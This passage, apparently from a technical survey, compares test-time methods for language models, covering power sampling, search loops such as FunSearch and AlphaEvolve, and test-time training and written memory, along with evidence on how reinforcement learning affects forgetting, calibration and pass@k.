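In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that none of these methods comes close to sampling from the power distribution in practice. When Metropolis–Hastings rewrites hundreds of tokens, the old and new versions can differ by tens of nats in log-probability. At α = 4, the algorithm therefore accepts almost every rewrite that is more likely and rejects almost every one that is less likely, so it moves towards a likely answer and gets stuck there.

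Power-SMC has a different problem. Within 64 tokens, a few of its 64 partial answers had nearly all the weight, so all 64 together were worth about eight equally weighted ones. By the end, the surviving answers came from only six beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 should have greatly changed how likely the outputs were, but it barely did.

If the samplers miss their target, a simpler method might work just as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-n with the model's own log-probability as the score. They also tried a version that generates 16 answers at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

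| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 |
| Best-of-n, average log-probability per token | 67.2 | 77.0 |
| Best-of-n with copying every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Training towards the power distribution | No usable result | 78.4 |

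The version with copying recovers nearly all of Power-SMC's gain on the base model, but the two methods are so similar that this mainly shows the exact weights are unimportant. Plain best-of-n, which judges only finished answers, recovers at most about half of Power-SMC's advantage over low temperature. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the improvements come from selection. That seems right, but on the base model it helps to select while the answers are still being written.

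The two plain versions also show a flaw in the target. The power distribution sharpens total log-probability, yet selecting answers by that total did worse than selecting by the average on both models, and slightly worse than not selecting at all on the base model. Every extra token lowers the total, so selecting by the total favours short answers. Averaging per token removes most of this bias. Tomihari and Sato got a similar result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A single answer from power sampling was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the best of four low-temperature answers, chosen by average log-probability. Generating four ordinary answers also takes far fewer tokens than one run of power sampling.

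Talwar and colleagues tested the target itself by training models towards it with reinforcement learning, using log p(x) as the reward. The base model collapsed into very short answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen model did better with this training than with any sampler, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 35.8% on GPQA for Power-SMC. They suggest that chat training had already made answers of a sensible length likely. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, however, scored 43.6% on MATH500 after training, below the 46.6% it scored with Power-SMC.

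The collapse is not conclusive evidence against the power distribution, because the training may have produced shorter answers than an exact sampler would. As Dai and Du noted, a model that cannot match its target distribution tends to learn a narrower one. Still, the power distribution does favour short answers, and imperfect samplers may work better than a perfect one because they only partly reproduce this bias.

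Tomihari and Sato avoided the collapse by running Metropolis–Hastings on 500 training problems and fine-tuning the model on the resulting answers. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's low-temperature score on MATH500 from 68.3% to 72.2%. Power sampling then requires extra computation only once, for training, rather than for every question. But the sampler had probably not converged to its target distribution when it produced the training answers, so the result is stronger evidence for the sampler than for the target distribution.

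### How much of reinforcement learning's gain this explains

Talwar and colleagues' criticism concerns why power sampling works and leaves the accuracy figures largely unchanged. With power sampling, a base model can come within a few points of its GRPO-trained version on MATH500 without any reward. For these models, much of what GRPO added was therefore already likely under the base model. Single-answer scores cannot settle the wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning also adds new abilities.

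Majority voting can also bring a base model level with one trained by reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B and returned the most common one, which was right 78.9% of the time on MATH500. The GRPO model scored 78.5% with one answer per problem. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical problems better than essays.

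If GRPO mostly sharpens the distribution, sharpening it again should add little. Ji and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with GRPO. Their sampler raised its MATH500 score from 49.2% to 50.2%, a difference of five questions, and its HumanEval score from 52.4% to 54.9%. On the base DeepSeek-Math-7B, it raised the MATH500 score from 36.2% to 46.4%.

This fits the sharpening explanation, but GRPO was not the only difference between the two DeepSeek models. The second also had supervised fine-tuning. In the original DeepSeekMath results, the fine-tuned model scored 46.8% on the full MATH test before GRPO. So sampling from the base model may have matched the fine-tuning, with GRPO adding the last few points. Low temperature also cut the GRPO model's MATH500 score to 41.2%, which is hard to explain if all sharpening has similar effects.

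The evidence also comes from small models and short tasks. The largest model Ji and colleagues tested was Qwen2.5-32B. Their sampler scored 74.8% on MATH500 with it, compared with 57.7% for ordinary sampling and 68.2% for low temperature, but they had no GRPO version of the model to compare. Azizi and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which was post-trained for long reasoning, from 73.6% to 77.8%, but they limited its answers to 2,048 tokens. None of these studies covers anything like the software tasks with hundreds of turns that developers now train models on. In those tasks, the text includes results from the environment, and a likely sequence of actions may still fail.

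### Random changes near the pretrained weights

If a base model is already close to solving these tasks, a small change to its weights, even a random one, might be enough. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this with a method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 copies of a model, adds a little random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a small set of problems. The best 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. It uses no gradients, and every copy starts from the original model.

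With the same training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters, both base and post-trained. RandOpt had an advantage, though, because it used 50 answers per question while PPO and GRPO used one. Voting over 50 answers improved the other methods too, and RandOpt did much worse when it used only its best copy.

Gan and Isola also found that, in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved accuracy by a given margin rose with model size. A change that helped on one task often hurt on others. They conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, which makes post-training easy with almost any method.

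Some of these specialists have learned very little. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from putting correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 came from correcting wrong answers. Gan and Isola found that much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that the weights need not change. They kept the model frozen and gave each copy its own random preference for some tokens over others by adding the same random numbers to its raw token scores at every step. Selection and voting worked as before. With 1,000 candidates, this raised the MATH-500 score of the post-trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes reached 74.7% with 1,000 candidates and 80.7% with 5,000.

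Ordinary voting over 50 samples, with no selection, scored 77.7%, so most of the gain on this model came from producing varied answers and voting on them. Selection mattered more for a weaker model. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored at most 34.3% with voting alone and 37.4% with selected weight changes. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful specialists may still exist near the pretrained weights, especially in models larger than the 7 billion parameters they tested, but RandOpt's results are not good evidence that they do.

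## Searching with a frozen model or training it on one problem

The benchmarks in the last section have known answers, and a method does well on them if it is usually right. For open problems in mathematics and engineering, nobody knows the best answer, but a program can often score an attempt, and one record-breaking attempt is worth more than thousands of decent ones. A user with such a problem can put a frozen model inside a search program or train the model on that one problem during the search.

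### A search loop around a frozen model

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which repeats four steps:

1. Pick two stored programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and put them in a prompt with the better one last.
2. Have the model write the next version.
3. Run the new program and score its output. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result.
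4. Store the program with its score, and start again.

FunSearch uses Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on a large body of code but not on these problems. The prompt looks like a file with versions 0 and 1 of a function, followed by the header of version 2, so the model only has to continue the file. FunSearch stores the programs in several separate populations to keep one early success from taking over the search. From time to time, it empties the worst half of the populations and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving population.

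One of FunSearch's problems was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. The researchers wrote a program that adds vectors one at a time and skips any that break the rule. The model wrote only the function that decides which vector to try next. FunSearch used around a million samples to find a set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

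AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, has a similar loop but uses stronger, post-trained models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro. The models read a stored program, its score and some advice about the problem, then propose edits to the program (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025, *ThetaEvolve*). One task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586.

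In both systems, the model starts each call with only the prompt. The database serves as memory, the rule for picking programs applies selection pressure, and a script keeps calling the model until the budget runs out. GEPA's prompt optimisation has the same structure, with prompts in place of programs. The system can therefore optimise for a goal over a million steps even though the model does nothing between calls.

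Storing partial progress also eases the coverage limit on best-of-n. Suppose a record score needs five changes to a program, and the model proposes each one in 1% of its attempts. If it started from scratch each time, it would propose all five together about once in ten billion attempts. If each change raises the score by itself, the loop can find and keep them one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Every intermediate version is a complete program, so it can be scored directly. The advantage disappears if the score rises only after all five changes.

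Improving the loop can therefore improve the results without changing the model. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) kept the same model, Kimi K3, in an existing search system, but limited the information it received when proposing ideas and used past experience to select among them. Final scores rose on all five scientific tasks. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, failed to converge on circle packing unless a person stopped it after 100 rounds and restarted it with different settings. AdaEvolve makes such adjustments automatically. It explores more when improvements slow, gives more of the budget to populations that are making progress, and prompts a model for a new strategy if they all stall.

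### Updating the weights during the search

A frozen model doesn't get better at a problem over 20,000 attempts, except through what its prompt contains. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) address this in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* with TTT-Discover, a form of test-time training that uses reinforcement learning to update the model's weights while it works on a single problem. The training is meant only to find one good solution, so the model's average performance doesn't matter.

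Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[exp(λR)],

where R is the reward of an attempt and λ plays the role that 1/β played in the tilted distribution. When λ is small, this is nearly the same as maximising the average. As λ grows, the best attempts dominate. Suppose one model always scores 1, while another scores 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, but with λ = 2 the second has the higher J, 3.7 against 2.

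In the update, each attempt gets an advantage of exp(λR) divided by the group's average of exp(λR), minus 1. Without the KL penalty, which TTT-Discover also applies, four attempts with rewards from 0 to 3 would get these advantages:

| Reward | GRPO | TTT-Discover (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | −0.99 |
| 1 | −0.45 | −0.94 |
| 2 | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| 3 | +1.34 | +2.46 |

GRPO makes the second-best attempt more likely, while TTT-Discover makes it less likely. A large λ can make training unstable early, and a small λ gives almost no signal later, when the attempts differ only slightly. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts λ for each starting solution.

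TTT-Discover also reuses earlier solutions. It chooses which stored solution s to build on by the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward so far from building on s, or the reward of s itself if the search has not yet built on it. P(s) is larger for solutions with a higher rank, n(s) counts how often the search has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c sets the amount of exploration. The second term shrinks as n(s) grows, so the search eventually returns to solutions it has rarely built on. Because Q uses the best result rather than the average, it again favours a solution that leads to one breakthrough and many failures.

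### Results against frozen search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a post-trained model with public weights. Each run trained the model with LoRA for 50 steps of 512 attempts each (25,600 in total) and cost about $500. They also ran best-of-n and, on some tasks, OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts.

| Problem | Best human result | Best-of-25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
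|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest, millions of points (higher) | 847.7 | 772.4 | – | 848.4 |
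| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The goal in each of the first three problems is to find a mathematical function that proves a tighter bound on a constant. TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on the first two, but AlphaEvolve's result of 0.9610 was better on the third.

These comparisons are not entirely fair to frozen search. Best-of-25,600 starts every attempt from scratch. OpenEvolve reuses solutions, but its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of space before the model finished. A separate test on the GPU program switches training and reuse on and off independently, with the same number of attempts, so it is more informative. The table gives the best running time in microseconds.

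| | No reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained model | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone barely reduced the running time, while reuse alone cut it by 61%. Adding training to reuse cut it by a further 42% and beat the best human program. When training with reuse optimised for the average reward instead of the best attempts, the running time was 1,986 microseconds, barely better than with the frozen model. Test-time training can therefore help a great deal, but on this task it depended on reuse and on rewarding the best attempts.

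In ThetaEvolve, which came out two months earlier and covers more tasks, Wang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without GRPO training, using three random seeds. With DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, 65 steps with training gave a slightly better average result on all four tasks than 100 steps without it. In circle packing, even the frozen 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's original record.

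With a post-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, the frozen runs had three times as many steps as the trained ones. Training still gave better results on circle packing (2.35 against 2.10) and on an autocorrelation problem. On the third task, which involves the determinant of a matrix, the frozen model had the better average (0.492 against 0.481).

ThetaEvolve also shows that training on one problem can help with others. Wang and colleagues froze the 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on circle packing and used it to search on two other problems. It did better on average than the original model, so it had probably learned something general about improving programs. However, training without the store of earlier programs did worse than searching with a frozen model that used the store.

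### Keeping the solver frozen

Three papers from October 2026 try to get the benefits of training without updating the model that writes the solutions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replace weight updates with written notes. Every two steps, the frozen model reviews the latest attempts and updates two memories. One holds up to 24 practical guidelines, such as a warning that a certain function does not accept a certain argument. The other records the ideas behind changes that raised the score. For half of the new attempts, the model picks a relevant idea and adapts it to the program it is improving. The rest of the setup, including the number of main attempts, is the same as in TTT-Discover or ThetaEvolve.

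Memory beat the published results of test-time training in all nine combinations of model and task. With gpt-oss-120b, it lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380862, compared with 0.380876 for TTT-Discover. It also needed less computation. With Qwen3-8B, a run on the first autocorrelation inequality took 4.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, including the extra calls to maintain the memories, compared with 29.5 × 10¹⁸ for test-time training.

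The size of the advantage is uncertain. Liu and colleagues copied the trained scores from the original papers, and some of the differences are tiny. With Qwen3-8B, frozen search matched the trained score on the first autocorrelation inequality even without memory. Time limits may also have differed. Liu and colleagues allowed each mathematics program 1,000 seconds, which they list as the original setting, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a limit of 600 seconds. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that these problems require weight updates.

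*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents Guidance-TTT, which trains a small adviser model instead. The adviser, Qwen3-8B in most runs, reads a summary of an earlier solution and suggests a change in plain language. A larger frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the code, and the resulting score is used to train only the adviser. This could make the training signal clearer, because a capable coding model is less likely to spoil a good idea with a programming error.

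On a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, the system scored 91.89 with a trained adviser and 84.85 with a frozen one, using the same models and number of attempts. On the GPU program, training the adviser improved the running time by only 2.5%. Showing the adviser a second earlier solution improved the GPU program but lowered the packing score from 91.89 to 82.12, a larger change than the gain from training.

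Jiang and colleagues also compared Guidance-TTT with training gpt-oss-120b directly, using TTT-Discover. With the same model as its frozen executor, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 on the packing puzzle for about $120, while TTT-Discover scored 83.72 for $283. Guidance-TTT made 3,840 attempts at about 3.1 cents each, and TTT-Discover made 25,600 at about 1.1 cents each. Guidance-TTT cost less because it made fewer attempts, and TTT-Discover might have scored nearly as well with fewer too.

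In *HARNESSTTT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a model to write the harness for an executor, a frozen Qwen3.5-9B. The harness consists of the executor's instructions, tools, reusable procedures and rules for when to restart. The executor uses each harness for up to 20 scored attempts, and the best score determines the reward for the model that wrote the harness.

One study compared three places to store lessons from the search: the weights of the harness writer, the text that a frozen harness writer reads, and the weights of the executor. All three methods started from the same model and had 320 runs. Training the harness writer gave the best final result on both mathematical problems tested, and it got there sooner. In a wider comparison, training the harness writer beat giving it written feedback on 11 of 13 tasks.

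This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that written memory worked better than training. But the two studies stored different lessons, and the written feedback in HarnessTTT was a different method from Liu and colleagues' pair of memories. The version that trained the executor also had only 320 runs, compared with 25,600 attempts in TTT-Discover, which may have been too few for it to learn.

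None of the comparisons in these papers held total computation equal. TTT-Discover's tests with and without training, ThetaEvolve's equal-step runs and Guidance-TTT's adviser test matched the model and the number of attempts, but the trained versions also computed weight updates. Ma and colleagues matched the number of runs. Liu and colleagues matched the main attempts and measured the computation, which was lower for the frozen model. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for frozen search than the same result at equal computation would be.

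The largest tables in the Guidance-TTT and HarnessTTT papers compare systems with different models and budgets, so they are weak evidence about training. Ma and colleagues list gpt-oss-120b for both TTT-Discover and SimpleTES, which searches with a frozen model. SimpleTES scores better on six of the seven tasks they share, but the two systems' budgets aren't matched.

### Which approach suits which problem

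The choice depends first on access to the weights. Someone who can only use the strongest model through an interface can search with it, or train a small open model to advise it, but cannot apply TTT-Discover to it. Using a stronger model may improve results more than training a weaker one, so it makes sense to compare the best available frozen model with the best trainable one.

Training also needs many attempts, because each update learns from a batch. This is practical when scoring an attempt takes seconds. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve++*, consider tasks where scoring takes much longer, such as designing a recommendation system, where testing one candidate means training it for up to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes each, scoring the 512 attempts in a single TTT-Discover update would take about 170 hours of machine time. They point out that one such update can take more machine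 time than an entire efficient search with a frozen model.

The paper's own method trains a small adviser on much smaller batches, while a frozen Gemini model writes the code. This method beat the same search without training on two of three tasks. On the third, both reached about the same score, but the trained adviser needed half the budget. So resource-intensive scoring rules out large-batch training of the solver, but not necessarily all training.

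Written memory is attractive when a few sentences can express the lesson, such as a coding error or a useful algorithm. A person can read the note and delete it if it is wrong. Notes and tools can also move to another model. When Ma and colleagues gave the harnesses developed with their 9-billion-parameter model to five other models, the average score rose for all five, by 1.2 to 13.4 points. Weight updates are more promising when the lesson is a slight preference spread over thousands of attempts, or when the history no longer fits in the prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend running the frozen search first either way, partly because its scores help set the reward for training.

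Both approaches need a scorer that can recognise small improvements. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that TTT-Discover currently works only with continuous rewards, and a frozen search has little to select from if every attempt gets the same failing score. The scorer also has to be accurate, because some of the thousands of attempts are likely to exploit its mistakes. OpenEvolve's circle-packing scorer lets circles overlap by up to a millionth, which matters when records differ in the seventh digit. Wang and colleagues had to shrink their circles slightly to confirm that their result still beat AlphaEvolve's. In a frozen search, one can correct the scorer and rescore the stored programs. Test-time training may also have changed the model's weights in ways that exploit the mistake, so it is safer to restart from the original model.

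## Checking what the base model keeps and loses

Freezing a model preserves its weights, so a developer can switch the steering off and have the original model back. While the steering is on, though, answers can still get worse or less varied. A large activation vector makes text incoherent, for example, and a reward model that favours a narrow range of answers can pick near-identical ones from a varied set of drafts. Training changes the weights, but a developer can keep a copy of the old ones, and removing a LoRA add-on is about as easy as deleting a prompt. Being able to go back is therefore rarely a reason to choose one approach over the other. It matters more how much of the original model's range remains while the system is working towards its goal, and developers need to measure this for both approaches.

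### A before-and-after test

The comparison needs four versions that all start from the same weights: the original model, the frozen model with steering on, the frozen model after someone has switched the steering off, and the trained model. With steering off, the frozen model should behave exactly like the original. If it doesn't, some of the steering is still in place, perhaps because the conversation still contains text written under it. Each version then goes through the same checks:

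1. Test skills that have nothing to do with the goal, such as translation for a model steered towards better mathematics. Grade content separately from format.
2. Measure calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. Ask multiple-choice questions, group them by the probability the model gave its answer, and compare that probability with the share it got right. The average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group, is the expected calibration error.
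3. Sample perhaps 16 answers to each open-ended prompt and count how many differ in substance. Record their length too, since DPO changed it a great deal in Gui and colleagues' tests.
4. On problems with a checkable answer, measure pass@k for values of k from 1 to a few hundred, and list which problems each version solved.

A model's uncertainty about the next token can be a misleading measure of variety in its output. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some models became less certain of the next token after RLVR while their final answers became more alike.

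For pass@k, the usual method is to draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate for k = 5 is 78%. If the steering includes a selection step, each of the k answers should be a finished output of the whole system. Five answers from best-of-16 then take 80 drafts, and the selector may throw away the only correct one.

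Sampling temperature also affects the comparison. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a base model's accuracy fell at temperatures above 1.0, while a trained model's stayed fairly stable. Testing both at the same high temperature would make training look better than it is.

### Forgetting unrelated skills

Ouyang and colleagues called the skills that InstructGPT lost in training an "alignment tax". The affected skills included reading comprehension and translation from French. To mix in GPT-3's original training, the researchers added a term to the objective:

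J(π) + γ · E[log π(x)],

where x is text from GPT-3's original training data and γ sets the weight of the new term. The model then had to keep predicting ordinary text while it learned to please the reward model. This reduced the losses on every test, though it did not remove all of them, and it worked better than strengthening the KL penalty.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that RLHF-style training causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and taught it mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and dozens with supervised fine-tuning. They varied the settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the models on six unrelated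 benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. The GRPO models' scores barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores, most sharply for models taught mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop on the benchmarks.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. This is surprising because those prompts are unrelated to the skills the model forgot. Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship most closely in a small image network trained first to recognise clothing and then to tell even digits from odd ones. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in that network's forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence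 explained 71%. The 96% figure that Lambert quotes in his textbook is from the image network.

The four-answer example shows why reinforcement learning might move a model less. Suppose C and D both pass the check. Reinforcement learning can reach a perfect score by dropping A and B and keeping C and D in their old proportions, which moves the model 1.6 nats, measured as KL(π ‖ π₀). Fine-tuning on a set in which every example is D also gives a perfect score, but it moves the model 3 nats. If every example is a correct answer that the model would have written one time in 1,000, the model moves 6.9 nats. In the experiments on mathematics and science, the example answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so they were probably quite different from what the small Qwen model would have written.

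Two further tests support this explanation. In the science task, a method that samples the model's own answers and imitates the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, even though it never penalises a wrong answer. A method that learned from other models' good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far the training answers are from the model's own, rather than on the algorithm.

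This is consistent with the alignment tax. *RL's Razor* compares two kinds of training at equal performance on a new task, and reinforcement learning can still cause a lot of forgetting if it moves the model far enough. The main comparison used language models with only 3 billion parameters, and the rewards came from automatic checks rather than human preferences. Every method in the study also changed the model's weights, so the study's rule may not predict how a prompt or an activation vector affects unrelated tasks. A developer can avoid harming performance on those tasks by applying the steering only to requests that need it.

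### Variety and calibration

Kirk and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of output variety, using Llama models they had trained for summarisation and for following instructions. The models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their answers to any one prompt were much more alike. The comparison was between two trained models, so it gives little evidence of how much variety the supervised stage had already removed from the base model.

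In 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to questions that the base model answered in many ways. When asked for a random number, for instance, it strongly favoured 97. Janus called this mode collapse and blamed RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had instead trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored highly. RLHF came with the next version, text-davinci-003.

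Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model repetitive, at least when people have selected the examples for quality. Here it isn't sharply distinct from reinforcement learning, because imitating a model's highest-rated outputs is close to the sampling-and-imitating method in *RL's Razor*, which counts as reinforcement learning. A model may therefore have lost some of the base model's variety even if nobody has trained it with RLHF.

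Post-training can also worsen calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, so the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 7.

Reinforcement learning might make a model overconfident because it rewards choosing the likeliest answer every time. Suppose that, given what the model knows, option A is right with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. A model trained to predict text scores best when it reports exactly those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% earns 0.52 on average, while one that always picks A earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model towards false certainty. However,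 GPT-4's post-training had several stages, so OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

Steering can have a similar effect on outputs. Sampling the same question at a temperature of 0.25 raises the share of A from 60% to 84%. But the frozen model's original probabilities are still available to anyone with access to them, which is an advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. After training, a developer who wants those probabilities has to run the old model as well, or correct the new model's confidence using questions with known answers.

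### How accuracy can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a language model can use two methods to solve geometry problems, algebra and drawing. Only algebra works on 80% of the problems, and only drawing works on the other 20%. The right method succeeds 30% of the time. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem, and at first it uses algebra 70% of the time. Algebra earns more reward on average, so reinforcement learning favours it until the model uses it 99% of the time.

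| Attempts per problem (k) | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 55.1% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 80.7% |
| 64 | 99.95% | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.0% |

The trained model does better than the base model with one or four attempts, but clearly worse with 16. On a drawing problem, its chance of success per attempt fell from 9% to 0.3%. The last row shows that it can still solve these problems but needs far more attempts.

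*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) formalises this mechanism as a theorem. If each method is the only one that can solve certain problems, any change in the mix of methods that raises average accuracy must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. If, in addition, the hardest problems depend entirely on methods with below-average success, the original model must overtake the trained one at some value of k. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve.

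That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem assumes a single mix of methods for all problems. A real model reads the problem before choosing a method. If the model in the example learned to recognise which problems need a drawing, it could reach 30% accuracy on both kinds and improve at every k. Liu's analysis also shows that, under idealised training, the reversal disappears if each problem has its own mix. The theorem therefore explains how a crossover can arise but doesn't prove that real training must produce one.

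### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues showed that such crossovers are common. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by RLVR. Their coding and visual tests started from post-trained models. In each area, the RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

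They also tracked one GRPO run that started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives results on two sets of mathematics problems. The training problems came from Omni-MATH, the harder of the two.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
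| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps raised single-answer accuracy on Omni-MATH by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried kept pass@256 on Omni-MATH at or slightly above the base model's level, so a loss is not inevitable. In their tests, a small KL penalty lowered pass@128 and left single-answer accuracy about the same.

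Yue and colleagues go further, arguing that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 with 1,024 attempts each, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. There is good evidence that these particular training runs mostly made existing solutions more likely. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions beat its base model at every k, which fits the earlier point about training on outside examples.

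Sampling from the base model can avoid some of the loss, as power sampling's higher pass@16 showed. Raising the trained model's temperature to restore its original entropy is less effective. Yue and colleagues found that this helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k.

### Whether longer or different training finds new solutions

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project from NVIDIA that trained a small model for thousands of steps on several kinds of task. ProRL argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can reach solutions that the starting model cannot find even with many samples. Yue and colleagues' run lasted 450 steps, so it can't rule this out.

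More steps alone do not seem to be enough. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps. They continued training the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, already heavily post-trained, and raised the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 512. After 123 hours, its mathematics score had risen from 61.7 to 62.9. Continuing with 16 answers gave 62.0 after 134 hours. They argue that small groups of samples miss many correct options, which can then lose probability by accident. The improvement is small, and a higher average score doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

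*Ring-Zero* (2026) has more direct evidence from a base model with a trillion parameters. Coverage, measured by pass@1024, rose early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while single-answer accuracy kept climbing. The paper calls these phases discovery and sharpening. Some of the early rise may have come from learning the required answer format, which earned a separate reward. Even so, the result shows that coverage need not fall from the start. The paper still treats knowledge from pretraining as an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

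Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked at individual problems instead of averages. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems and tracked the test problems it had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the average hid these gains because more of the previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

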